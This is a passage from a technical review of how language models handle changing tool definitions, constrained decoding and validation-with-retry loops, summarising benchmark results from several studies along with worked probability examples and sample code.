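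Repair ran on 16% of DICE-BENCH tasks and 32% of BFCL tasks, and raised total token use by 33% and 47%, respectively. In a timed BFCL run, it added about 3.5 seconds per task on average. Putting the card of current fields in the first prompt, with no repair, takes less compute. This scored 0.810 on BFCL, about the same as the full method, but only 0.770 on DICE-BENCH.

The benefit of repair varied by model. On BFCL, it raised a larger Qwen model's accuracy from 0.635 to 0.845, but Llama-4-Scout's rose only from 0.635 to 0.665 because the model often failed to name a tool even on the retry. The accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, the only closed model tested, fell only from 0.865 to 0.840 when the interface changed, and repair brought it back to 0.860. The large gains therefore come from small open models of one family, and a company using a stronger model may have much less accuracy to recover.

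The researchers also invented the changes themselves and checked them against 11 entries from the change logs of the software companies Notion and Stripe. Six entries matched their description or schema changes, three resembled their changes to the tool list, and two were larger redesigns that the experiment did not cover. The comparison makes the invented changes plausible but doesn't show how often each kind occurs.

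### Extra tools and false descriptions

To find out which part of the interface mattered most, Chattopadhyay and colleagues changed one part at a time on DICE-BENCH:

| Change | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Description only | 0.013 |
| Argument schema only | 0.007 |
| One extra tool | 0.047 |
| All three | 0.050 |

Across 300 tasks, adding the extra tool reduced the number of correct answers by about 14, and renaming or reordering fields reduced it by about two. But each original task had only one tool, so the extra tool introduced a choice where there had been none. Going from 40 tools to 41 may do less harm. The researchers did not repeat this breakdown on BFCL, where the combined changes did more damage.

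Tool descriptions can matter much more when they are false. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered the inputs of ten models on long office and software tasks, and analysed the changes to tool definitions for one of them, Hunyuan-3-High. Rewriting a description lowered its score by 21.1 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for adding a fake tool. In one case, the new description of a file reader wrongly stated that it could open only certain file types. A call does not fail when a description is wrong in this way, so the model gets no sign of the error. These figures are weak evidence because they amount to about four tasks out of 19 and one out of 23. Still, they suggest that the small effect in the DICE-BENCH test applies to descriptions that stay broadly true.

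### Different schemas for the same action

Companies also merge, split and reorganise tools for engineering reasons. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by rewriting one set of tools in 32 ways. They confirmed that each version could carry out the same 168 simulated actions, such as setting a thermostat or adding a calendar event. Nine open-weight models tried 2,748 requests with every version, and two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, tried them with 13 versions. A request counted as a success only if the model carried out exactly the right actions.

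The original thermostat tool, `set_thermostat`, takes a zone, a mode and a temperature. These are some of the equivalent versions:

- **Split:** each mode gets its own tool, such as `set_thermostat_mode_heat`.
- **Merged:** a single tool called `execute` handles all the heating actions, and the model names the one it wants in a field.
- **Transaction:** the model opens a transaction, sends the zone, mode and temperature in separate calls, and then confirms.
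- **Discovery:** the model must first request a list of the available actions and their arguments.

Splitting tools did little harm, while merging all the tools in a domain lowered the success rate by a median of 19 percentage points. Wrapping the arguments in an object, reordering them or removing the descriptions changed each open model's success rate by at most four points. The transaction and discovery versions were the hardest for most older models. Qwen3-4B succeeded on 77% of requests with the original tools, 28% with transactions and 7% with discovery. Each closed model's success rate also varied by 32 points across the versions. The closed models did worst when they could see the tools for all 12 domains at once, which fits the finding that extra tools cause errors.

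The effect of merging also depended on how the merged tool's arguments were laid out. In the flat layout, each action has its own labelled fields, such as `set_thermostat::zone`. In the shared layout, all actions use one `arguments` object. In the separate layout, each action has its own object, and the model fills in only the one it needs.

| Model | Original tools | Merged, flat | Merged, shared object | Merged, separate objects |
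|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84% | 83% | 20% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76% | 75% | 43% | 54% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 79% | 0% | 24% | 76% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77% | 36% | 32% | 3% |

No merged layout works well for all four models. A company that merges its tools in the flat layout would notice almost no difference with Qwen3.5-27B, but every request would fail with Gemma-4-12B.

Some of these failures are only errors in the form of the call. With the flat merged tool, Qwen3-4B often called `set_thermostat` directly instead of using `execute`. When the researchers' software carried out such calls anyway, the model's success rate rose by 38 points, recovering almost all of the loss. Code that translates old calls into the new form could therefore prevent many such failures, provided the meaning of the old call is clear.

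The models in this experiment saw only the new schema, so the experiment measures how sensitive they are to schema design, not how outdated instructions affect them. The researchers also rewrote the tools of several existing benchmarks. On BFCL, merging lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score from 73% to about 6%, though here the software dropped invalid calls without returning an error message or allowing a retry. Removing descriptions lowered the same model's BFCL score by 23 points, far more than in the simulation.

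The most useful result for a company planning such a change is that about 100 real requests per version were enough to rank the versions well. The rank correlation with the full results was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with only 0.57 for simple instructions generated from the schema alone. Further training raised Qwen3-4B's score on the discovery version from 7% to 75%, but it helped only with the versions included in training, not with new kinds of change.

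### Updates that change results without an error

An update can also change the result of a call that still works. From Python 3.12, the built-in `sum()` function adds floating-point numbers more accurately. The sum of ten values of 0.1 used to be 0.9999999999999999 and is now 1.0. A program that compares such sums with stored ledger totals can start reporting mismatches.

Companies increasingly ask a language model to repair code after an update. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how many wrong repairs pass a company's checks in *Accepted but Wrong*. They built 73 tasks around 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript programs) and the SQLite database. In the main experiment, each repair had to be chosen from code fragments the researchers wrote, so they could run every possible repair against hidden tests and count the wrong ones that would pass a given check.

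A check that ran the repaired program on typical inputs let through 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input, written from the release note to exercise the documented change, cut this to 6.5%. With or without this input, the check blocked 1.0% of correct repairs. For the `sum()` change, an invoice of 1,200.00 plus 240.00 gives the same total in both versions, but adding ten values of 0.1 gives different totals.

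The researchers accepted an extra input only if it exposed the fault in the unrepaired program, so its success was partly guaranteed. But GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost commercial model, did nearly as well without seeing the program or the hidden tests. It wrote up to three inputs per task from the release note and the requirements, and these cut the share of wrong repairs that got through to 7.0%. The share was higher, at 15.7%, when the check used only the inputs that the model had labelled as ones where the old result should still hold, because it had often mislabelled the inputs that revealed the change.

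The exact rates depend on which wrong repairs are available. When the researchers later added fragments that matched the old program on typical inputs, 16.8% of the resulting wrong programs passed even with the extra input.

Models also wrote whole programs. Among wrong programs that ran without an error, the extra input cut the share released from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. GPT-5.6 Luna, a stronger model, made few mistakes, but they were harder to catch, and the share released fell only from 71.3% to 48.1%.

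### A changed default

The meaning of an omitted field can also change between versions. In the GitHub case described earlier, leaving out `private` meant a public repository in version 1.3 and a private one in version 1.4. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, by Kim and Kang, shows how an ordinary rollout can mix the two versions.

A company that upgrades gradually runs old and new copies of a server side by side. The model reads the version 1.4 definition and correctly leaves the field out. The request contains the tool's name and arguments but not the version the model read, so the network may pass it to a copy running version 1.3. Kim and Kang ran two copies of each version and sent requests to them at random. Every request that the model had formed for 1.4 and that reached 1.3 asked for a public repository. (They recorded the requests without creating any repositories.)

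A rollback has the same effect. In another test, requests formed for version 1.4 were waiting for approval when the deployment software replaced every copy with 1.3, and all of those requests became public. Keeping each user on one version prevents the mix-up during a gradual upgrade, but not after the company has removed that version.

A validator accepts the request under either version. Comparing the two definitions would reveal this change, but it can't reveal a change in the underlying code when the definition stays the same. DBHub, a database connector, publishes the same relevant definition in versions 0.22.2 and 0.22.6. In read-only mode, the older version runs a command that changes the database, while the newer one rejects the same command.

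Kim and Kang propose recording the version with each request. If that version is no longer available, another may carry out the request only if a prior analysis of its code shows that the effect stays within what the user approved. In a small comparison of six waiting requests, their system completed the three that would still create private repositories and blocked the three that would create public ones. A stricter rule requiring the exact original version blocked all six.

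### Explicit arguments and versioned definitions

The simplest protection is to state every value that matters. Both GitHub versions applied `private: true` when the request included it. Having ordinary code add fixed policy values like this is safer than making the model fill in another required field, since required fields can lead models to invent values.

Setting a value explicitly works only if the receiving version supports that setting. A connector for Microsoft's Azure cloud service added an option to control public network access, with access off by default. The previous release had no such option and left access on, so it would have ignored an explicit instruction to turn access off.

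With version numbers, a company can learn of a change before it reaches its model. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) recommends a new major version for any breaking change to a tool's schema, with the old schema kept available while users move over. But version information is often missing. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a survey of public MCP servers, found that the registry listing them does not version tool definitions. The survey recommends adding versions and publishing machine-readable differences between them.

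A rule that reacts only to breaking changes would miss many others. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) compared successive releases of 39 public MCP servers and found 1,197 changes to tools' argument schemas. Of these, 580 left every old call valid, but 412 of those also allowed something new. For example, a tool that runs commands on a user's computer gained an argument for choosing the command interpreter, and company rules written for one interpreter might not suit another.

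A person approving every schema change would have had to do 1,197 reviews, or 2,004 if changed descriptions counted too. A few servers produced many of the changes, so a typical company might see far fewer. A company could instead rerun its fixed test set whenever a definition changes and have a person review only the failures. Storing the tool's version with each saved example also lets software discard examples that no longer apply.

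### One registry for definitions and code

Agrawal (2026) uses the term "tool drift" for when the tool definition a model sees and the code that runs change separately until they no longer agree. A company that writes its own tools can remove this source of drift by generating both from the same record. *REGAL*, Agrawal's paper, describes such a system at Adobe for answering questions about software, such as why an app's crash rate rose.

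In REGAL, engineers describe each measure once in a central registry. For a finance team, an entry might look like this:

```yaml
id: unpaid_invoice_total
description: Total of approved invoices not yet paid, including tax
function: sum_unpaid_invoices
access: finance
cache: 1 hour
```

When the system starts, it uses each entry to generate the tool's schema, the description for the model, the access rule and how long it may reuse a stored answer, so an engineer who changes the entry changes all four. The model can choose only from the generated tools and can't write its own queries. This prevents it from inventing a formula inside a query, but also from answering a question that no tool covers.

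REGAL keeps versions of each definition, and a separate archive holds the original data. If the company decides to exclude disputed invoices from the unpaid total, it can recalculate earlier months under the new rule. Otherwise a chart could show a sudden fall caused only by the new definition.

Agrawal tested a prototype with a few engineers and did not compare it with other designs under the same conditions. He reports no count of mismatches before and after, so the case for the registry rests on its design more than on measured results. A person still writes the description and the function separately, though both sit in the same entry. If someone changes `sum_unpaid_invoices` to exclude tax and leaves the description alone, the system will generate a tool that returns 1,200.00 for the example invoice, with a description that tells the model the figure includes tax.

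## Forcing valid structure while the model writes

Constrained decoding blocks invalid tokens as the model writes, whereas a validator can reject output such as `"total": "1440.00"` only afterward. If `total` must be a number, the software removes the quotation mark from the available tokens when the model is about to start that value, so the model has to write a number. This prevents most of the structural faults that occur with a prompt alone, such as code fences and missing fields. The number can still be incorrect, and researchers disagree about whether the constraint itself can cause such errors.

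### How the blocking works

The program that does the blocking is called an engine. It works in five steps, of which the last four repeat for every token:

1. **Compile the schema.** The engine translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which text counts as a valid record.
2. **Track the state.** It notes where the output stands in the grammar, for instance at the start of the value of `total`.
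3. **Block illegal tokens.** It sets the probability of every token that can't come next to zero.
4. **Renormalise.** It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. **Sample.** The software picks a token and adds it to the output, and the engine updates the state.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the blocking and renormalising as one formula. With p for the model's own probability and q for the probability after blocking:

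q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) = p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) × 1[yₜ is legal]/Zₜ

The bracket equals 1 for a legal token and 0 for any other, and Zₜ is the total probability the model gives to the legal tokens. Suppose after `"total":` the model gives 60% to `1`, 2% to `2`, 30% to a quotation mark and 8% to `null`. Only the digits are legal, so Zₜ is 0.62. The probability of `1` rises to 0.60/0.62, or about 97%, and the probability of `2` rises to about 3%.

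For a flat record, the grammar can be a finite automaton. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, defines this as a finite set of states, an alphabet, a rule that gives the next state for each state and character, a start state, and a set of states in which the text may end. Nested records also need a stack to track which objects are still open. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a single token made of two closing braces. The first brace closes the inner object, and the second is legal only if the outer object already has all its required fields.

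Blocking invalid tokens can slow generation or speed it up. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) timed three engines with the same model. Llama.cpp and Outlines took 27 to 47 milliseconds per token, compared with 15 to 17 without blocking. Guidance took 6 to 9, because it can skip running the model where the grammar allows only one continuation, such as the rest of a required field name.

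The guarantee covers only finished records. If a reply reaches its length limit halfway through an object, the record is unreadable. This is a likely reason why one small model in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues produced readable JSON for only 88.4% of maths questions, even with blocking.

### Legal tokens that lead to a wrong value

An engine checks whether each token is legal at that point in the output, without accounting for how likely the model is to reach a valid ending afterwards. This can distort the result.

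Suppose the invoice schema has a `country` field that permits only "United Kingdom", "Ireland" and "Other", and the supplier is in the United States. The model gives the token `United` a 90% probability and `Other` 10%. After `United`, it would write `Kingdom` 1% of the time. After `Other`, it would close the quotation marks 90% of the time and otherwise add more words.

Both tokens are legal at the first step, so the software picks `United` 90% of the time. The engine then blocks `States`, which raises the probability of `Kingdom` from 1% to 100%.

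The alternative is to condition on the whole value being valid, which means keeping the model's relative probabilities for complete valid outputs:

P(y | valid) = P(y)/P(valid)

The model reaches a valid value through `United` with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and through `Other` with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090. `Other` therefore accounts for 0.090/0.099, or about 91%, of the probability of reaching a valid value.

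| Value | No blocking | Step-by-step blocking | Conditioned on a valid whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| "United Kingdom" (wrong) | 0.9% | 90% | 9.1% |
| "Other" (correct) | 9.0% | 10% | 90.9% |
| Invalid | 90.1% | 0% | 0% |

Sampling exactly from the conditioned distribution is intractable (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026, *The Format Tax*), because the engine would have to know, for every candidate token, how likely the model is to finish validly from there. Several research methods approximate this sampling. Discarding invalid outputs and starting again gives the right proportions, but in this example it would take about ten attempts on average.

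Numbers can go wrong in a similar way. In a hypothetical case from Geng and colleagues, a model is about to write 89,000 where the correct form is 89000. The engine blocks the comma, and the model writes 890000 instead.

The country example is extreme because the model behaves as if the permitted list were missing from its prompt. If the prompt includes the list, a capable model should give most of the probability to `Other` from the start. Lee and colleagues excluded blocking without format instructions from their experiments because it produced incoherent output.

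### Schema rules that engines enforce

JSON Schema has dozens of keywords, and engines support only some of them. Geng and colleagues collected about 10,000 real schemas and compared six engines, including the ones behind OpenAI's and Google's services. The table shows what the engines supported in late 2024, according to their documentation and code.

| Schema rule | Guidance | llama.cpp | Outlines | XGrammar | OpenAI | Gemini |
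|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list of values | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| At least one of several schemas (`anyOf`) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text pattern | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Text length | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Number of items in a list | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Range of a whole number | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Exactly one of several schemas (`oneOf`) | No | No | No | No | No | No |
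| Conditions (`if`) | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| No repeated items in a list | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Schemas with every rule supported | 70% | 66% | 60% | 53% | 33% | 33% |

All six engines have probably changed since, so the table is more useful for seeing which rules are hard to enforce than for choosing an engine. The benchmark also belongs to the Guidance project, whose own engine ranks first.

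An engine can accept a schema and still fail to produce a valid record. Outlines accepted 72% of schemas with 30 to 100 fields but produced a valid record for only 29%, mainly because it ran out of time. The limit was 40 seconds for compiling and another 40 for generating. OpenAI's service accepted only 13% of these schemas but produced valid records for nearly all of those it accepted. A small Llama model with no engine produced valid records for 38% of the schemas.

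An engine that meets an unsupported rule can refuse the schema or ignore the rule. Ignoring it is riskier, because the company may believe the engine enforces it. On the official JSON Schema test suite, XGrammar let through at least one invalid record in 38 of 43 test categories, while Guidance did so in one. A company should therefore still run an ordinary validator on the finished record.

Enforcing a rule can also hide a fault. Verma's tests limited notes to 250 characters. An engine that supports length limits would enforce this by allowing only a closing quotation mark after character 250, so a note could be cut off mid-sentence and the record would still pass.

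JSON Schema itself can't express some rules. It can require that `total` is a positive number, or that a record marked "paid" has a payment date. But it can't calculate with two fields or compare them, so it can't require that the total equals the net amount plus tax, or that the due date falls after the invoice date. It also can't check values against the source document. Those checks need application code, which the next section covers.

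### What the providers' modes guarantee

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, the 2024 strict mode combines blocking invalid tokens with training the model to produce output that matches complicated schemas. In OpenAI's own test, a new GPT-4o model matched complex schemas 100% of the time, compared with under 40% for an older GPT-4. At launch, the mode supported only part of JSON Schema and, as Willison noted, required every object to forbid extra fields.

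OpenAI now promises to keep the model from omitting a required key or "hallucinating an invalid enum value", meaning a value outside a closed list. This is much narrower than a promise of no hallucination, since the model can still choose the wrong value from the list. The mode also reports refusals in a form that code can detect and handle separately from records.

Anthropic offers two modes, one for the model's reply and one for tool calls. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes the tool-call mode as grammar-constrained sampling, another name for the method above, and limits it to a subset of JSON Schema. If a booking tool needs a whole number of passengers, the ordinary mode may send "two" or "2" as text. Anthropic guarantees that strict mode will send a whole number, such as 2, but the model can still choose the wrong one. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer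 Platform* (2025), the feature entered public beta in November 2025 and became generally available in February 2026.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rejects any schema with unsupported rules before the model runs, which is safer than ignoring those rules. AWS can take up to about 90 seconds to compile a new schema into a grammar, which it then keeps for 24 hours. After editing its schema, a company should send a test request so that no customer has to wait for the compilation.

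### The dispute over accuracy

The argument about whether forced structure makes answers worse goes back to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) by Tam and colleagues. According to Fan's *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), that study found that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in JSON, XML or YAML, and that stricter restrictions did more damage. Will Kurt of dottxt, which sells constrained-decoding software, replied that the study's prompts and schemas were poor. Geng and colleagues then used Kurt's prompts with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found small gains from constrained decoding. On school maths problems, accuracy rose from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the engine.

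*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop, on 1,000 short problems such as counting balls in a box or tracking who holds a key.

| Result | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid record | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer, even in an invalid record | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answer in a valid record | 12.0% | 11.0% |
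| Valid record with a wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The fall from 19.7% to 11.0% includes right answers that a strict parser would have thrown away. Among answers a program could use, the difference is one point and could be due to chance. The last row matters more to a company. Code could reject the 38.5% of replies that were visibly broken without enforcement, but with enforcement almost all of the wrong answers arrived in valid records.

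Averages also hide differences between models. Both Qwen models lost accuracy when Ray enforced the schema, while SmolLM2 gained because it was bad at writing JSON unaided. Accuracy still fell from 39.0% to 23.7% for a larger Qwen model with 3 billion parameters.

In Ray's calendar test, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model turned 200 requests into calls to a calendar tool, with a title, date, start time, duration, attendee and topic. With the prompt alone, 91.5% of the calls were correct. With the schema enforced, only 48.0% were, though every call was valid in both cases. Of the 104 incorrect calls made with the schema enforced, 102 had only the duration wrong. One booked 180 minutes for a request that specified 30.

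### When blocking cannot lower accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, blocking can't reduce the chance of a correct answer. Let y* be the correct answer, written exactly as the grammar requires. After blocking, its probability is

Q(y*) = P(y*)/(Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

where each Z is the share of probability on legal tokens at one step along the way to y*. No Z can exceed 1, so Q(y*) is at least as large as P(y*). It is larger if the model gave any probability to an illegal token along that path.

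The country example satisfies the theorem. On the path to "Other", Z is 1 at the first step and 0.9 at the second, so the probability of the correct value rises from 9% to 0.09/0.9, or 10%. But the probability of "United Kingdom" rises from 0.9% to 90%. The theorem compares blocking with a single raw reply and counts an invalid reply as no worse than a false one. A company that rejects invalid records and then retries them or sends them to a person would do far better without blocking in this case.

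The theorem also requires that the grammar accept the correct answer. If an invoice has no due date but the schema permits only text in that field, the correct value, `null`, has zero probability. The grammar can also exclude a correct answer because of its form. If a company's parser strips code fences, it can use a fenced record, but an engine that forbids fences prevents the model from writing one. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the assumption.

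Field order can cause the same problem. JSON Schema allows `net` and `total` in either order, but some engines require a fixed one. To accept k required fields in any order, a finite automaton has to track which ones have already appeared, which takes at least 2ᵏ states, or more than a million for 20 fields. Cao and colleagues measured the effect of a fixed order on a diffusion language model, which fills in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. On a tool-calling benchmark, the model's accuracy was 37.27% with a fixed order and 81.56% when the fields could come in any order. A model that writes from left to right may be less sensitive, but a fixed order can still exclude the version it was most likely to write.

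Finally, the prompt and the reasoning must stay the same. If the model has to reason inside the JSON, blocking may change the reasoning as well as the answer. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the effect could then be positive or negative.

These conditions cast doubt on blocking as the cause of the calendar result. All 200 replies to the prompt alone were valid, so the true share of invalid replies is very unlikely to be above 1.5%. If both modes had used the same prompt, and the engine had accepted everything the validator accepted, blocking could have changed only about that share of replies, which is too few to explain a fall of 43.5 points.

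Several other causes are possible. The one prompt Ray prints for the task names the calendar tool but none of its six arguments. Every reply in the prompt-only mode used the right argument names, so that mode may well have had fuller instructions. The engine may have imposed its own field order or spacing. It may also have had a fault, since SmolLM2's accuracy on the main problems changed when Ray switched serving programs. The duration is the only number in the schema, so an error in handling numbers would fit the pattern, but the experiment doesn't test this. The result is weak evidence that blocking itself harms answers, but much better evidence that switching on a schema mode can damage a working system without causing any validation errors.

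The experiments in *Constrained Decoding* support the theorem when its conditions are met. Ten open models had to join the last letters of four names, reasoning freely before they gave the answer in JSON. Enforcing the JSON format did not lower any model's accuracy. Nine models gained at most 1.2 points, and the tenth gained 12.9.

The gains were larger when the grammar also required exactly four letters. Llama 3 8B rose from 53.6% to 71.0%. On one question, a model correctly listed the letters a, a, d and y but then wrote "aaday". With the four-letter rule, it wrote "aady". Requiring a three-letter currency code could help an invoice system in the same way. However, the paper's largest gains depend on strict scoring, which counted even correct JSON inside a code fence as a failure. Gemma 2 9B rose from 0% to 86.7% on school maths, but only 0.2% of its replies without the grammar had parsed.

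### Separating the prompt from the blocking

Lee and colleagues tested whether the damage begins with the prompt, before any blocking. They gave six open-weight models maths, science and logic questions and compared three set-ups: a free-form answer, a prompt that requested JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, and the same kind of prompt with blocking.

Average accuracy was 61.5% for free-form answers, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7% when blocking was added to that request. Most of the loss therefore came from asking for the format. Accuracy changed significantly, up or down, in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of them the change already appeared with the prompt alone.

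Blocking did more harm in some cases than the average suggests. Asking for JSON lowered Qwen3-32B's maths score by 6.8 points, and adding blocking increased the total loss to 12.7 points. But the scoring gave credit for right answers in broken records, so these figures measure reasoning rather than usable output. Blocking raised the share of valid JSON replies from 65.0% to 96.2%. A company with a strict parser would probably get more usable right answers with blocking, despite the small loss in reasoning.

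Size alone doesn't explain how many points a model loses. Without blocking, Qwen3-32B lost 5.8 points on average across the formats, more than the 3.4 lost by SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters. Among closed models, GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost nothing on average. Training on structured output may explain the difference, but the companies haven't published enough to show this. The results for GPT-5.4 nano are weak evidence for it. The model handled enforced JSON well, but its maths accuracy fell by 59.4 points with enforced XML, where it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of answers.

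The amount of structure matters too. Fan compared three approaches on 100 competition maths problems: a short request for a prose answer, a detailed request for prose, and a request for the same details in a JSON schema. Nothing enforced the schema token by token.

| Model | Short prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
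| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Much of Haiku's loss came from the limit of 2,048 tokens, which about half of its JSON replies reached. With a limit of 8,192, its accuracy was 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini never reached the original limit, and raising it barely helped. With a much simpler schema that had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, neither model lost more than a point compared with prose. Lee and colleagues also used simple schemas, which probably explains why they found no loss for Haiku.

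Fan argues that a detailed format competes with the problem for a model's limited capacity, so strong models lose accuracy only when the problem is hard enough. Claude Opus 4.7 did fall from 96.2% to 91.0% on harder competition problems, but that is a net loss of seven answers out of 133 and could be chance. Sonnet appears unaffected in the table, but this is also uncertain, because it scored only 60% and 63% when Fan repeated the detailed JSON test later. Fan attributes the lower scores to a change in Anthropic's service, but the other Sonnet results stayed the same.

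### Reasoning first, formatting last

Most of these researchers recommend letting the model work out the answer before it writes the record. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence on blocking. In one of Fan's tests, GPT-4o solved 56.3% of the problems in prose and 17.0% when the JSON had only an answer field. Adding a single field for reasoning raised the JSON score to 58.7%. The reasoning field has to come before the answer because each token can depend only on the ones already written.

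Forced tool calls can cause the same problem. GPT-4o-mini scored 60% when it answered in prose but 10% when Fan forced it to reply with a tool call, because it wrote the arguments without working through the problem first. A company that needs the model to calculate something should allow text before the call or use a model that reasons separately.

Another option is to make two calls, one to answer the question in prose and one to convert the answer into the required format. This takes longer than a single call and uses roughly twice as many tokens. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, it significantly improved results in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened them in two. Switching on a model's built-in reasoning improved results in 43 combinations but worsened them in 11.

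*Thinking Before Constraining* does both stages in one call. The model first writes freely. When it produces a trigger token, the engine switches on and forces a valid record, and the model can still draw on the reasoning it has just written. An opening brace is a risky trigger because it can also appear in the reasoning. The end-of-text token is safer, since the model normally produces it only when it has finished. In the group's later experiments, the method added fewer than 15 tokens per answer.

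With this method, Llama 3 8B solved 77.9% of school maths problems, compared with 48.9% when the engine forced JSON from the first token. But the prompts in that comparison asked for a prose answer, which contradicted the grammar when the engine allowed only JSON. When Nguyen and colleagues later used prompts that matched each format, the figures were 77.8% and 71.8%. The mismatch therefore probably caused most of the original gap, though reasoning first still had a six-point advantage.

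Reasoning first probably helps less with ordinary extraction. Reading a printed due date takes little reasoning, though working out which of three amended totals applies may take a lot. The values GPT-5.5 invented for Usman's required fields suggest that reasoning first also can't make up for a schema with no place for the right answer.

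## Validating the finished output and retrying

Ordinary code can check rules that constrained decoding can't enforce, such as whether an invoice's total equals the net amount plus tax. When a record fails a check, the program can return the error to the model and ask for another record. Retrying repairs most format faults, but some models invent a value that passes the check.

### The loop

This short program makes up to four attempts at one invoice:

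```python
def extract(invoice, max_attempts=4):
    errors = []
    for attempt in range(max_attempts):
        text = call_model(invoice, schema, errors)
        record, errors = parse_json(remove_fence(text))
        if not errors:
            errors = check_schema(record)  # fields, types, permitted values
        if not errors:
            errors = check_rules(record)   # e.g. net + tax = total
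        if not errors:
            return record
    return send_to_person(invoice, errors)
```

Each retry prompt includes the errors from the previous attempt. After four failures, the program passes the invoice to a person, though for a less important record it could report a failure instead. SchemaShield-Lite, the repair method for tool calls, is a shorter version of the same loop.

The checks run in this order because the program can't add up the amounts until it has confirmed that they are numbers. However, this order can delay the discovery of errors. If the model returns the tax as text and also gets the total wrong, the first error message mentions only the tax. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* found no violations of rules that compared fields, such as a requirement that a stated count match the length of a list. But records that failed an earlier check never reached those rules,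 so this is weak evidence that models follow them.

Timeouts and rate limits need separate handling. They leave no record to correct, so the program should wait and repeat the same request.

### What validation libraries add

Companies can use Pydantic for some of these checks instead of writing them all themselves. A programmer describes a record once as a Python class. Shapiro and colleagues explain that this class defines the fields and validation rules and can also generate a JSON Schema for the model. Programmers can add their own rules, such as comparisons between fields.

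Pydantic's default settings are more lenient than the invoice schema used so far. They convert types where possible and ignore extra fields, so the string `"1440.00"` would pass as a total and become a number. A record with `amount_total` instead of `total` would still fail, but only because `total` is required. If the programmer had made `total` optional, Pydantic would drop the unknown field and accept a record with no total.

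PydanticAI, a library built on Pydantic, adds the retry loop, tools and logging. A programmer can write a check that rejects a database query and sends the model a specific message, such as "Return one read-only query." Instructor and Guardrails AI are other tools for structured output. Some tools of this kind enforce the format during generation, while others repair the finished output.

A library may report success when only the call to the provider has succeeded. Shapiro and colleagues therefore validated every record again with their own code. They recommend separately logging the provider's output, the output that passed the schema check and the results of the task checks.

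### How many calls to expect

Suppose each attempt fails with probability f, whatever happened on earlier attempts, and the program stops after N attempts. It always makes the first call, makes a second with probability f, a third with probability f², and so on. The expected number of calls is

1 + f + f² + … + fᴺ⁻¹ = (1 − fᴺ)/(1 − f)

and the chance that every attempt fails is fᴺ. If f is 20% and N is 4, the program makes about 1.25 calls per invoice, and only 0.16% of invoices go to a person.

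Real failures tend to repeat, because each attempt uses the same document, schema and model. Suppose that one invoice in five has a supplier name too long for its field, and that the model always copies names in full. The first-attempt failure rate is still 20%, but those invoices fail all four attempts. The average per invoice rises to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 calls, and 20% of invoices go to a person.

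In a small test by Shapiro and colleagues, Agno, a Python library for building agents, produced valid output for 80% of 25 records without retries. Allowing retries raised the average to 1.6 calls per record but left validity at 80%, which implies that every failed record used all four allowed calls and none was repaired.

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, gives the example of USEagent, a coding agent that solved 33.2% of its tasks on one attempt. If attempts were independent, five of them would solve 1 − 0.668⁵, or 86.7%. The reported figure for five attempts was 49.5%, even though each attempt started afresh. Yang attributes the gap to some tasks being harder than others.

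The failure rate can also change between attempts as the model responds to the error messages. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to produce 475 records in Verma's tests, and the published counts imply the following results:

| Attempt | Records tried | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 475 | 475 | 100% |
| 2 | 475 | 235 | 49.5% |
| 3 | 235 | 144 | 61.3% |
| 4 | 144 | 24 | 16.7% |

The loop produced 451 valid records, averaging 2.8 calls per record attempted. The rate rose on the third attempt because many replies had just lost the code fence that had hidden a value over its length limit. All 144 fourth attempts followed a message about a length limit, and 120 succeeded. More attempts might have repaired some of the other 24, since 23 had received the length error only once.

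### What the error message should contain

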